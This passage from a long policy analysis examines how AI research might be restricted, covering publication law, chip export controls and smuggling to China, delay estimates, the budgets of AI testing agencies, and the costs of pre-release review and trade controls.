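No appeals court ruled on the ban, and Scher and colleagues note that it remains unresolved whether the doctrine is constitutional. The case shows that a judge may stop publication if Congress has passed a specific law and the danger is extreme. That reasoning would be much harder to apply to an AI method, because the same method might improve both a medical tool and a hacking model, and its author may not know which will matter more. The American government also built most of the early nuclear weapons program itself, in secret, whereas companies and universities in many countries developed modern AI and published much of it. Even a successful injunction may not achieve much, since other people in this case had worked out enough to print the secret within months.

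Scher and colleagues also cite the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets officials forbid an inventor from disclosing an invention described in a patent application. Officials have issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography. An AI company could avoid this law by not applying for a patent.

### What export law exempts

Export rules don't restrict most research. Their exception for published material, which Harvard Law Review traces to First Amendment values, covers both papers and software. The rules also exempt *fundamental research*, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily share widely, if the researchers intend to publish and haven't accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. This exemption reflects a 1985 directive from President Ronald Reagan, under which the government should classify federally funded fundamental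 research if it wants to control it.

A university group that plans to publish a new training method therefore needs no license to discuss it with a foreign student. A company that intends to keep the same method secret can't use the exemption for published material, but it usually doesn't need a license either, because the control list, which has detailed entries for making chips, apparently has none for training language models. If BIS added one, the company might need a license to show its training code to a foreign employee. But unless Congress or BIS also changed the exemption, the company could escape the control by posting the method online, which would defeat the control's purpose.

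Governments could avoid much of this by regulating tools and services instead of papers. A rule that limited sales of chip-design software, or stopped a company from using a new model for AI research, would restrict what the company does and leave everyone free to write about it. Officials could also check compliance more easily, since software suppliers have customer lists and developers have logs of how their staff use a model. Such rules would still miss free software and open-weight models. If a downloadable model became good enough to do frontier research, officials could only try to control the chips it ran on.

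### Recent proposals

A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025, which has not become law, would forbid Americans to conduct AI research in China or with Chinese organizations. It would also ban imports of AI technology from China and exports of it to China. The bill would prevent Americans from working with Chinese organizations on AI safety, but it would not stop Chinese researchers from reading American papers.

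Most of the 2026 proposals concern *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build their own successors. In September, Representative Ro Khanna announced plans for a bill that *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) identifies as the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban self-improving AI until the federal government had adequate safeguards. According to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, a new agency would have auditors in every frontier laboratory, and developers could face criminal penalties for disabling containment systems or activity logs.

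The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Sanders and Casar would restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, but its pause would also stop a lot of ordinary research. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill would forbid anyone to train, modify or fine-tune a system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. Under a literal reading of that ban, a university could not fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta trained with almost four times that much computation. Some reckless violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

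*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a speed limit instead of a ban, including a 60- to 90-day wait before new models help build their successors. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that this would still let progress accelerate dramatically, Common Dreams reports. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about Anthropic's unilateral promise of a 14-day wait, and supposes that only six more generations of Claude may remain before a critical level of ability. Over six generations, 14-day waits would total 84 days and 90-day waits about a year and a half. The actual delay would be shorter, because staff could keep working with the previous model.

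A waiting period also needs a definition of AI research. Anthropic's promise covers research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. If an engineer asks the new model to fix a bug in software that handles both customer requests and training data, it is hard to say whether the fix counts as research. An evaluator inside the company could ask the engineer, but an official reading a quarterly report would probably never hear about the fix.

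*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests using incentives rather than banning the research. The government would decide in advance what level of automated research would pose severe risks. If companies passed that level, it would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest projects to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The law would not have to define which knowledge is forbidden, but a company that expects to beat its competitors by automating its research would need a very large incentive to slow down. Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, and for now they mostly recommend preparation, such as giving the government a better view of how far companies have automated their research.

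## The case for tighter controls and the objections to it

Ideas and published models are hard to contain, so the case for controlling inputs depends mostly on chips. The argument doesn't require controls to keep anyone from advanced AI forever. It has five premises:

1. Building an advanced system takes scarce inputs.
2. Governments can deny those inputs to unsupervised developers.
3. Denial delays those developers by a useful amount of time.
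4. Governments and companies use the time to test models, strengthen defenses and make rules.
5. Controls don't speed up rivals or drive work further out of sight.

Nobody has measured how controls affect hidden groups. The closest natural experiment is the American restrictions on chip sales to China, which began in October 2022. The comparison is imperfect because China's AI companies are large and their government supervises them. They can get chips in more ways than a hidden group can, so controls that slow them would probably also slow a small hidden group that trains its own models.

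### How scarce chips are in China

Some people in Chinese AI say they are short of chips. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a former ByteDance researcher said shortages of chips and good data had led some labs to copy Anthropic's Claude instead of building their own infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a Reuters report that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. But Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said there was "no need to worry" about American restrictions because his company could link many weaker chips together.

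These people have reasons to distort the truth. Huawei sells competing chips, and a lab that has fallen behind may prefer to blame its chip supply. Purchases are better evidence. TechCentral points out that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have spent billions stockpiling Nvidia chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that in 2026 Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, of a kind normally used for gaming and design, to run AI. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers.

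A common objection is that clever developers need fewer chips. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on at least some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. But American labs can copy efficient methods once they are published and apply them to far more chips. They can also run more experiments, so a lab with little computing power has no obvious advantage in finding new methods. Efficiency therefore helps an outsider match earlier frontier models much more than it helps it match current ones.

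The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) points out that China could gain an advantage in manufacturing even if controls on training compute worked perfectly. Open models reduce the computing power that factories need to use AI, and factories that use AI generate valuable industrial data. This matters for economic competition, but it is not an objection to controls meant to delay dangerous abilities.

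### How much got through

Controls have left China with a small share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Chinese companies can use somewhat more because they also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts their total at about an eighth of the world's computing power.

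China has obtained much of its computing power by getting around the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power through 2025. For 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts smuggling at 22% and renting abroad at 24%, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the White House said Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand.

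Most of the renting was legal. The Trump administration never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and replaced it only in November 2026. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, this left a gap that let data centers multiply in countries such as Singapore. The years since 2022 therefore can't show what tight controls would have done, because the controls were leaky and officials kept changing them.

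Enforcement can work, at least for a time. After Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chip exports, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Smugglers may have found other routes, so the drop in total supply was probably smaller. The Commerce Department had only eight export-control officers abroad in 2025 and expects to have 20 by the end of 2026.

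### Working out the delay

The value of a control depends on how long it holds someone back. Suppose an outsider's *effective computation*, which is its computing power adjusted for better training methods, grows by a factor *g* every year. Controls then cut the outsider's computation to 1/*k* of what it would have been. The outsider needs *D* extra years to reach any given level, and *D* is the time in which growth makes up for the cut:

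*g*ᴰ = *k*, so *D* = ln *k* / ln *g*

As an illustration, if controls cut computation tenfold (*k* = 10) and effective computation grows 15-fold a year (*g* = 15), the delay is 2.30 / 2.71, or about 0.85 years. Effective computation grows at that rate if training runs grow fivefold a year and methods improve threefold. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown more slowly, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. With the same improvement in methods, *g* is about 10 and the delay is about one year.

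Because of the logarithm, harsher controls have diminishing returns. A hundredfold cut delays the outsider only twice as long as a tenfold cut.

Leakage shortens the delay quickly. If the outsider also obtains a share *s* of its original supply by smuggling or renting, it has 1/*k* + *s* of that supply, and the effective cut is 1 / (1/*k* + *s*). The table starts from a tenfold cut.

| Share that leaks through | Effective cut | Delay if *g* = 15 | Delay if *g* = 5 |
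|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10-fold | 10 months | 17 months |
| 10% | 5-fold | 7 months | 12 months |
| 20% | 3.3-fold | 5 months | 9 months |
| 40% | 2-fold | 3 months | 5 months |

The first 10% does the most damage because it doubles the outsider's computing power. The last column shows that the same controls gain more time when the whole field progresses slowly.

The formula assumes that the outsider's effective computation grows at the same rate as everyone else's, but from a lower level. An outsider with a fixed stock of chips gains only from better methods. If those improve threefold a year while the frontier grows 15-fold, the outsider falls almost another year and a half behind each year. Cutting off future chip supplies can therefore matter more than the size of the initial reduction. But if the outsider builds its own chip industry and its effective computation grows faster than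 the frontier's, the delay shrinks.

A hidden group can also avoid the wait by downloading a model. The best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four months in early 2026, so controls can't delay such a group much longer than that unless progress on open models slows too. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so controls on large Chinese developers also delay the models a hidden group could download.

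### What the controls did to Chinese models

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes an IFP estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. IFP calculates that this should put the American labs about 13 months ahead, based on how AI ability has grown with computing power, so *g* in the formula above would be about 13. IFP also estimates that distillation lets the Chinese labs close about half of that lead, which would otherwise require four times as many chips.

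The predicted gap of six and a half months is close to the observed one. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The match may be partly luck, because there is little evidence on how much distillation helps. In one DeepSeek experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This shows that distillation can work very well on one kind of task, but it doesn't show how many months distillation saves a frontier developer.

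The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends on the test. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis that put Chinese models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the usual estimates because American labs often keep their best models internal for longer before release. In July 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 6% performance gap, the smallest so far, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. By November, Tom's Hardware was reporting that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The November rule on renting can hardly explain a gap between models that developers had already trained.

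The whole gap also cannot be attributed to export controls. Measuring their effect would require comparing China with controls to China without them, rather than to the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, so they might have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals even without controls. If lack of money alone would have left them with a quarter of the American computing power, controls would account for only the other factor of four, or about half of the 13 months. The Chinese government has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying some American chips that the US government allowed.

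If American officials stopped all the smuggling and renting in IFP's estimate for 2026, Chinese developers would lose 46% of their computing power. Under the formula, with *g* at 13, that would delay them by just under three months, or longer if their supply then grew more slowly. The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by some months, but the evidence doesn't show that they account for the entire American lead.

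### Whether anyone uses the time

A delay is useful only if people use the time. Dario Amodei argues that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible so that they have "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None had a clear answer. If officials always want a larger lead before they slow down, controls will never produce the pause that is supposed to justify them.

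ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that the United States could already exercise some caution without losing much of its lead. If American labs held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer for models to copy, so the balance between them might hardly change. Restricting American labs' computing power would also reduce their lead by less than one might expect. At IFP's growth rate, a lab that gave up half of its computing power would fall behind by only about three months. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the reduction in computing power, which also limits what chip controls achieve.

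A delay of a few months is long enough for some tasks but not others. Anthropic's partners, with early access to Mythos, could scan and repair critical software in that time, but Congress has been considering licenses and mandatory tests since 2023 without passing a law. A government could use the delay better by deciding in advance what it will do when testers find a particular danger.

### Selling chips to keep rivals dependent

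Opponents of tight controls argue that a country that can't buy American chips will learn to make its own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell more advanced chips in China because he thinks it is important for AI systems around the world to run on American technology, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*. US officials seem to have accepted part of this reasoning in December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that they expected limited sales of the H200 to slow China's push for independence while newer chips stayed off-limits.

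Some evidence supports the opponents. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) finds that American controls coincided with faster chip production in China, and that scarcity probably encouraged many of the innovations in Chinese open models. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's platform to Huawei's, which would make it less dependent on Nvidia. Huawei's revenue from AI chips rose almost 14-fold in nine quarters, to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Escape Velocity* by the analyst firm Futurum. The firm expects foreign constraints to stop limiting China's chip supply in 2027 or 2028.

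But Huawei started from a low base. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million, and each Huawei chip is much weaker, so its total output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data to the processor quickly. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China makes that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

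Chinese chips are also harder to use. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that Huawei's chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the controls should remain because Huawei can't catch Nvidia. David Feith, another supporter of controls, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make 1–2% as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026.

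The case for selling also depends on Chinese companies buying American chips when Washington allows it. IFP points out that in 2025 Chinese regulators banned purchases of two downgraded Nvidia chips, apparently to promote domestic ones. After Washington approved the H200, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it. If Beijing intends to become self-reliant whatever Washington does, sales give Chinese developers more computing power in the meantime without making them dependent on American chips for long. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China emphasizes efficiency and wide adoption because of Beijing's own priorities as well as shortages.

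The controls probably made Chinese companies more eager to buy from Huawei, but they also limited what Huawei could make. Export rules on chipmaking machines keep the manufacturer of Huawei's chips from printing circuits as fine as those in Nvidia's, and other rules ban the sale of advanced memory to China. Blocking finished chips while allowing sales of the machines would encourage self-reliance much more.

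Most prominent advocates have interests at stake. Nvidia would earn money from the sales. Anthropic says tighter controls and less distillation could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028, and it competes with the Chinese developers. David Sacks argued that "every month counts" in the race with China but pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. According to 80,000 Hours, the New York Times found that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he shaped AI policy. Sacks says ethics officials approved his position.

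China can also retaliate. It cut off shipments of rare earth minerals and magnets during the trade dispute of 2025, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to restore those shipments. If a government may trade away a control in the next negotiation, companies and defenders cannot count on it to give them much time.

### Driving work out of sight

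Tighter rules could make some AI work harder to observe. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the data center company knows who the customer is, and American officials can ask. If the chips move to a warehouse in China, officials lose track of them and of who is using them. Mint reports that people in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that some small data center companies with only Chinese customers may find it more lucrative to smuggle their chips into China than to look for new customers.

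Officials can reduce this risk by letting some renting continue under a license. The November rule allows this in principle, because officials consider applications case by case. If they reject nearly all applications, data centers will have less reason to apply. A license that required the customer to disclose its large training runs would delay Chinese developers less than a ban, but officials would know more about what those developers were building.

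### Why dangerous abilities spread from the leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why testing the largest developers and delaying everyone else might work well together. They write a model's performance as

*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*))

Here *i* is the money spent on computing power for training, *h* converts money into operations, and *a* converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve *h*, and better methods improve *a*.

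These improvements have two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training a model to recognize images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that the same budget buys a better model. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had described the same two effects for training data.

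Because both effects happen at once, the biggest spenders usually reach a new ability first, and smaller developers follow. Suppose chip performance per dollar doubles every two years and methods improve threefold a year, so the cost of a given ability falls about 4.2-fold a year. If a company first reaches a dangerous ability by spending $1 billion on training, a company with $100 million could follow after about 1.6 years, and a group with $1 million after about 4.8 years. Controls can lengthen these delays by raising prices. If an unsupervised group had to pay smugglers double for its chips, it would need about another six months.

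The model has exceptions. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, so a specialized biological model could be dangerous without a leader's budget. Published or stolen weights let other people avoid the cost of training. Pilz and colleagues also point out that when a task has a practical ceiling, leaders eventually gain little from further progress, and smaller developers can catch up.

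The value of the delay also depends on whether an ability favors attackers or defenders. A leading developer could use its better model to find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. But even a much better model might not find a cure for a biological agent that someone designed with a weaker model's help. In that case, controls would only postpone the danger, unless people used the time to put other protections in place, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

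### Whether testing and controls need each other

A testing law could encourage developers to move to countries that don't require tests. But a developer that moves still needs chips, and most of the world's supply is in the United States. Export licenses and reports on foreign data centers would make a large move hard to hide. They might not prevent an American company from moving, so a testing law should cover the company wherever it trains its models.

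Controls on the inputs for building AI models need a standard for deciding who may have them. The current American rules depend mainly on where a company has its headquarters, not on whether anyone supervises its work. A government could instead offer large amounts of computing power to developers that test their models, protect the weights and allow inspections. This would give foreign companies a reason to cooperate.

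Test results can't be the only standard, though, because they help show whether a model is dangerous but not whether its owner is trustworthy. A hostile intelligence service could let inspectors test its model and later use the same chips to plan attacks. Officials would still have to check who owned the developer and what the developer was doing. Foreign governments might also object to an arrangement that let Washington decide which of their companies could build advanced AI.

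Testing and chip controls don't depend on each other equally. A test can stop a supervised company from releasing a dangerous model even without chip controls, although the benefit may last only until someone else publishes an equivalent. Chip controls can slow outsiders down, but without tests defenders may not know what to prepare for. Suppose reviewers discover in March that a new model can break into a common type of industrial system. If open models with the same ability follow four to seven months later, operators have until some time between July and October to repair their systems. Controls that delayed the open models by another three months would move that deadline to between October and January.

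## What testing and controls cost

Testing and controls have five kinds of cost: the tests themselves, staff at public agencies, compliance work at companies, delays, and lost trade. These are hard to add up because some of the figures are bills, others are budgets, and one of the largest is a fall in share prices. Many of the figures come from people who want more money for an agency or fewer rules for an industry.

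### Running the tests

The computing power for a test is cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, so a dozen runs at that price would cost about $2,000. Ordinary benchmarks cost similar amounts. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, costs several hundred dollars for a frontier model, and that a related benchmark that includes images costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. High costs strengthen the paper's case for its own cheaper testing method, but its figures come from a public leaderboard that records what each run cost.

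The price of running a benchmark depends heavily on the model being tested. On *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of Earth science tasks, Claude Fable 5 cost $3,272 to test and DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $44. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) reported that Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, cost $197 to run on GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1 at April 2025 prices. Fifty passes at $3,000 each would cost $150,000, far less than training a frontier model.

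Skilled staff cost much more. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. If ten engineers had worked on it full-time at $195,000 a year, close to the most AISI pays ordinary staff, they would have earned about $800,000, or 400 times the cost of those dozen runs. Testers can reuse a range, but only until models solve it every time, as GPT-6.2 Astra already does. These figures exclude the damage from tests that go wrong, such as OpenAI's July evaluation, in which Hugging Face bore part of the damage.

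### Budgets and staff of the testing agencies

Most of the leading developers are American, but Britain spends far more than the United States on testing their models. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Britain's AISI has about 100 employees and £360 million ($480 million) of government money. That sum probably covers several years. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the regular budget of CAISI, the American counterpart, at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies that AISI gets roughly $80 million a year.

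Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million this year. By its count, AISI has almost six times as much money (just under $90 million) and more than three times the staff, which would put CAISI at about 30 people. The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

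AISI pays its staff less than their expertise is worth to AI companies. Apart from senior leaders, they earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at those companies. A small institute can find enough people willing to do that for a while, but a compulsory system that needed several hundred testers might have to pay much closer to what the companies do.

The White House wants to spend more on CAISI in fiscal year 2027. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives the proposed total as $27 million, while *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, gives $28 million. The request includes 34 new AI positions, which could roughly double CAISI's staff. The same request would cut NIST's research on measurement and standards by $19 million in biotechnology and $28 million in quantum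 technology.

A House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. OpenAI has also asked for more funding for CAISI. A center with enough staff to finish reviews quickly would benefit OpenAI, but it might also find more problems. If CAISI had $100 million and reviewed 20 models a year, it could spend up to $5 million on each.

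### The cost of enforcing export controls

BIS, the export-control agency, already costs more than either testing agency. Congress gave it $235 million for 2026, and it has requested $450 million for 2027, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The requested budget would pay for 1,077 positions in total, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Only part of the money would go to controls on AI chips, because BIS also controls many other goods and investigates imports for possible tariffs.

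BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin". In his prepared testimony (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*), he asked to raise enforcement spending from $122 million to $301 million and positions from 299 to 669. Enforcement officials abroad would increase from 25 to 65. Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement, S&P Global reports.

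Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, says new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) puts the cost of 290 agents and 23 support specialists at nearly $152 million, or about $485,000 each. BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, so the claim is possible. But a few cases can make up much of the total, such as the $95 million penalty for Cadence, which sells chip-design software. Fines would also fall if enforcement led companies to stop breaking the rules. Lutnick and Kessler were both asking Congress for money when they made their case.

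### Company compliance

Published estimates of what companies would spend are poor. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats two estimates for the EU's AI Act, one of up to €400,000 to bring some systems into compliance and one of up to 17% of development costs. For a model that cost $1 billion to develop, 17% would be $170 million, hundreds of times the first estimate. Neither estimate is specific to frontier models, so they are of little use for predicting what OpenAI or Anthropic would pay.

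Estimates for American laws are no better. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from AEI, which is generally skeptical of regulation, suggests that the burden could run into billions of dollars across the economy, but also calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". As an alternative, it reports estimates from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which were asked to play compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to follow a BIS rule and new provisions of California's consumer privacy law. The chatbots didn't have companies' time records, so their answers are a weak basis for predicting the cost of a frontier testing law.

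By a rough calculation, compliance would take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. If a developer needs 30 people for documentation, audits and dealings with officials, at $400,000 each a year, and pays outside auditors another $5 million, it spends $17 million a year. That is 3.4% of revenue for a company taking in $500 million, the level above which California's heavier duties apply according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, and about 0.04% for a company taking in $40 billion. The leading developers already do much of this work voluntarily, so a law would add less than $17 million to their costs.

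### The dispute over 14, 30 or 90 days

Delay probably costs developers much more than the tests do, and they fought hardest over it before the June 2026 executive order. BGR, a lobbying firm, reports that the draft Trump was due to sign on 21 May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. Trump rejected the draft hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

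BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called this "a minor win for the tech industry", because the rest of the order had barely changed. Sacks and other advisers warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

A delay matters more when the field moves quickly. Models have typically held first place on Epoch AI's capability index for about seven weeks, and in early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four months. The table compares these periods with the three lengths of delay in the dispute and with the 60 days that the American AI Security Act would allow after an extension.

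| Length of review | Share of seven weeks in first place | Share of a four-month open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 29% | 11% |
| 30 days | 61% | 25% |
| 60 days | 122% | 49% |
| 90 days | 184% | 74% |

A model that takes first place usually holds it for seven weeks, so a 30-day review would use up over half of that time if the developer's rivals didn't have to wait. If every leading developer waited 30 days, all their releases would move back together and each model could still lead for seven weeks. Customers would lose instead, because they would get each new model about a month later.

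The comparison with open-weight models is more worrying for American developers, whose four-month lead would shrink to about three months if foreign developers faced no review. The lead would shrink less if those foreign developers learn by copying released American models.

These delays don't necessarily accumulate. A company that releases six models a year and waits 30 days for each doesn't end up 180 days behind, because it can work on the next model during the review. The delays would add up if the company also had to stop using the new model to build its successor.

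When testing delays a release, the developer loses the extra money the new model would have earned over the old one. If that is $300 million a month, a 30-day delay costs about $300 million and a 90-day delay about $900 million. Society may lose less, because customers spend some of the money on other products. It may also lose more, if hospitals or banks have to wait for a model that could have found flaws in their software. The developer could shorten the delay by giving officials access while it finishes its own tests.

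A short review can still be useful. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, though it may have started testing earlier. The New York Times reports that AISI's testers broke the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Fourteen days may therefore be enough to run existing tests, but investigating a surprising result could take much longer.

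### Delay after release

The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that a delay after release causes extra work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says customers might need to find every internal tool that used the models, directly or through another provider, and turn it off or switch it to another model. Companies with foreign employees might also need to check who could still reach the suspended models.

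Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so many customers had a substitute. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig, which sells advice on such problems, warns that a company might have to repeat its validation before switching. The firm doesn't estimate the cost in dollars. No court examined Legion LegalTech's claim of existential harm.

The shutdown lasted little more than half as long as a 30-day review, but it interrupted work that customers had already built around the model. A review before release only postpones such work, so it should usually cost customers less than a shutdown of the same length after release.

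Chip sellers also have to wait for export licenses. In a July letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the average export license took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. BIS processed 30,500 applications in 2025, 20% fewer than its annual average for 2019–2023. Warren is a leading Democratic critic of the administration, but she took most of these figures from BIS's annual reports. The figures cover all controlled goods, so the wait for AI chips may differ.

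### What suppliers lost when BIS listed their customers

Economists have measured the cost of lost trade more carefully than most of the other costs. In *Securing Technological Leadership*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study revised in 2025, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) examined what happened to American suppliers after BIS put their Chinese customers on its restricted lists. The researchers are academics and Federal Reserve economists with no obvious commercial interest in the result.

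They matched the listed Chinese organizations with a database of companies' suppliers and customers. They compared each affected supplier with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after. The two groups had followed similar trends before the listings, which makes it more likely that the listings caused the later differences.

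The share-price analysis covered 250 listings that affected 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. In the 20 days after a listing, a supplier's shares fell an average of 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict. The average loss in market value was $857 million. Multiplied by 156 suppliers, that is about $130 billion, the study's headline figure.

The suppliers' revenue also fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to similar companies. Their operating profit fell by about a quarter of its usual level. Their investment didn't fall significantly, which suggests that they cut staff without giving up their long-term plans. Banks also lent them less and charged them more.

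American suppliers didn't replace the lost sales with new customers at home or in allied countries during the three years studied. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps because they feared future listings or illegal resale. The listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers. Non-American companies that already supplied the listed companies earned more revenue, especially those in countries allied with the United States.

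The $130 billion is investors' estimate, soon after each listing, of the profit the suppliers would lose over many years, not an annual cost to the economy. Some investors share that loss through broadly diversified funds. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* (Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, 2025) finds that mutual funds holding the affected shares had lower and more volatile returns. Neither study measures whether the controls made anyone safer.

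The findings may also not apply well to AI chips. Most of the affected suppliers made electronics or industrial machinery, and the share-price data end in 2022, when the broad AI chip controls had just begun. A machinery maker may struggle to replace a Chinese buyer, whereas Nvidia can sell its chips to someone else as long as demand exceeds supply.

Nvidia lost money on the H20, its chip for China. After the US began requiring a license to export the chip there in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments. It also could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and expected to lose another $8 billion in sales the next. These figures come from Nvidia, which opposes the controls, but it could face penalties under securities law for misleading investors. The charge was large partly because the chip had few other buyers. Controls should waste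 less if officials announce them before a company designs a product for the restricted market.

### Retaliation by China

China can make controls more expensive by restricting its own exports. In December 2024, one day after BIS announced new chip controls, China banned shipments of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use gallium and germanium in chips and fiber optics. Shortly before the ban, the US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete Chinese ban on those two metals would reduce American output by about $3.4 billion. The effect would be larger if factories that depend on them had to stop.

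In May 2023, China also barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, citing security risks. Analysts widely saw the ban as retaliation for American controls, though China did not describe it that way.

In October 2025, China announced much broader controls on rare earths shortly after BIS had extended the Entity List to subsidiaries. Both governments then suspended their new measures for a year. The retaliation therefore deprived the United States of an enforcement tool as well as costing it money. But not all of China's restrictions were a response to chip controls, because the two countries were also fighting over tariffs.

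### Effects without a price

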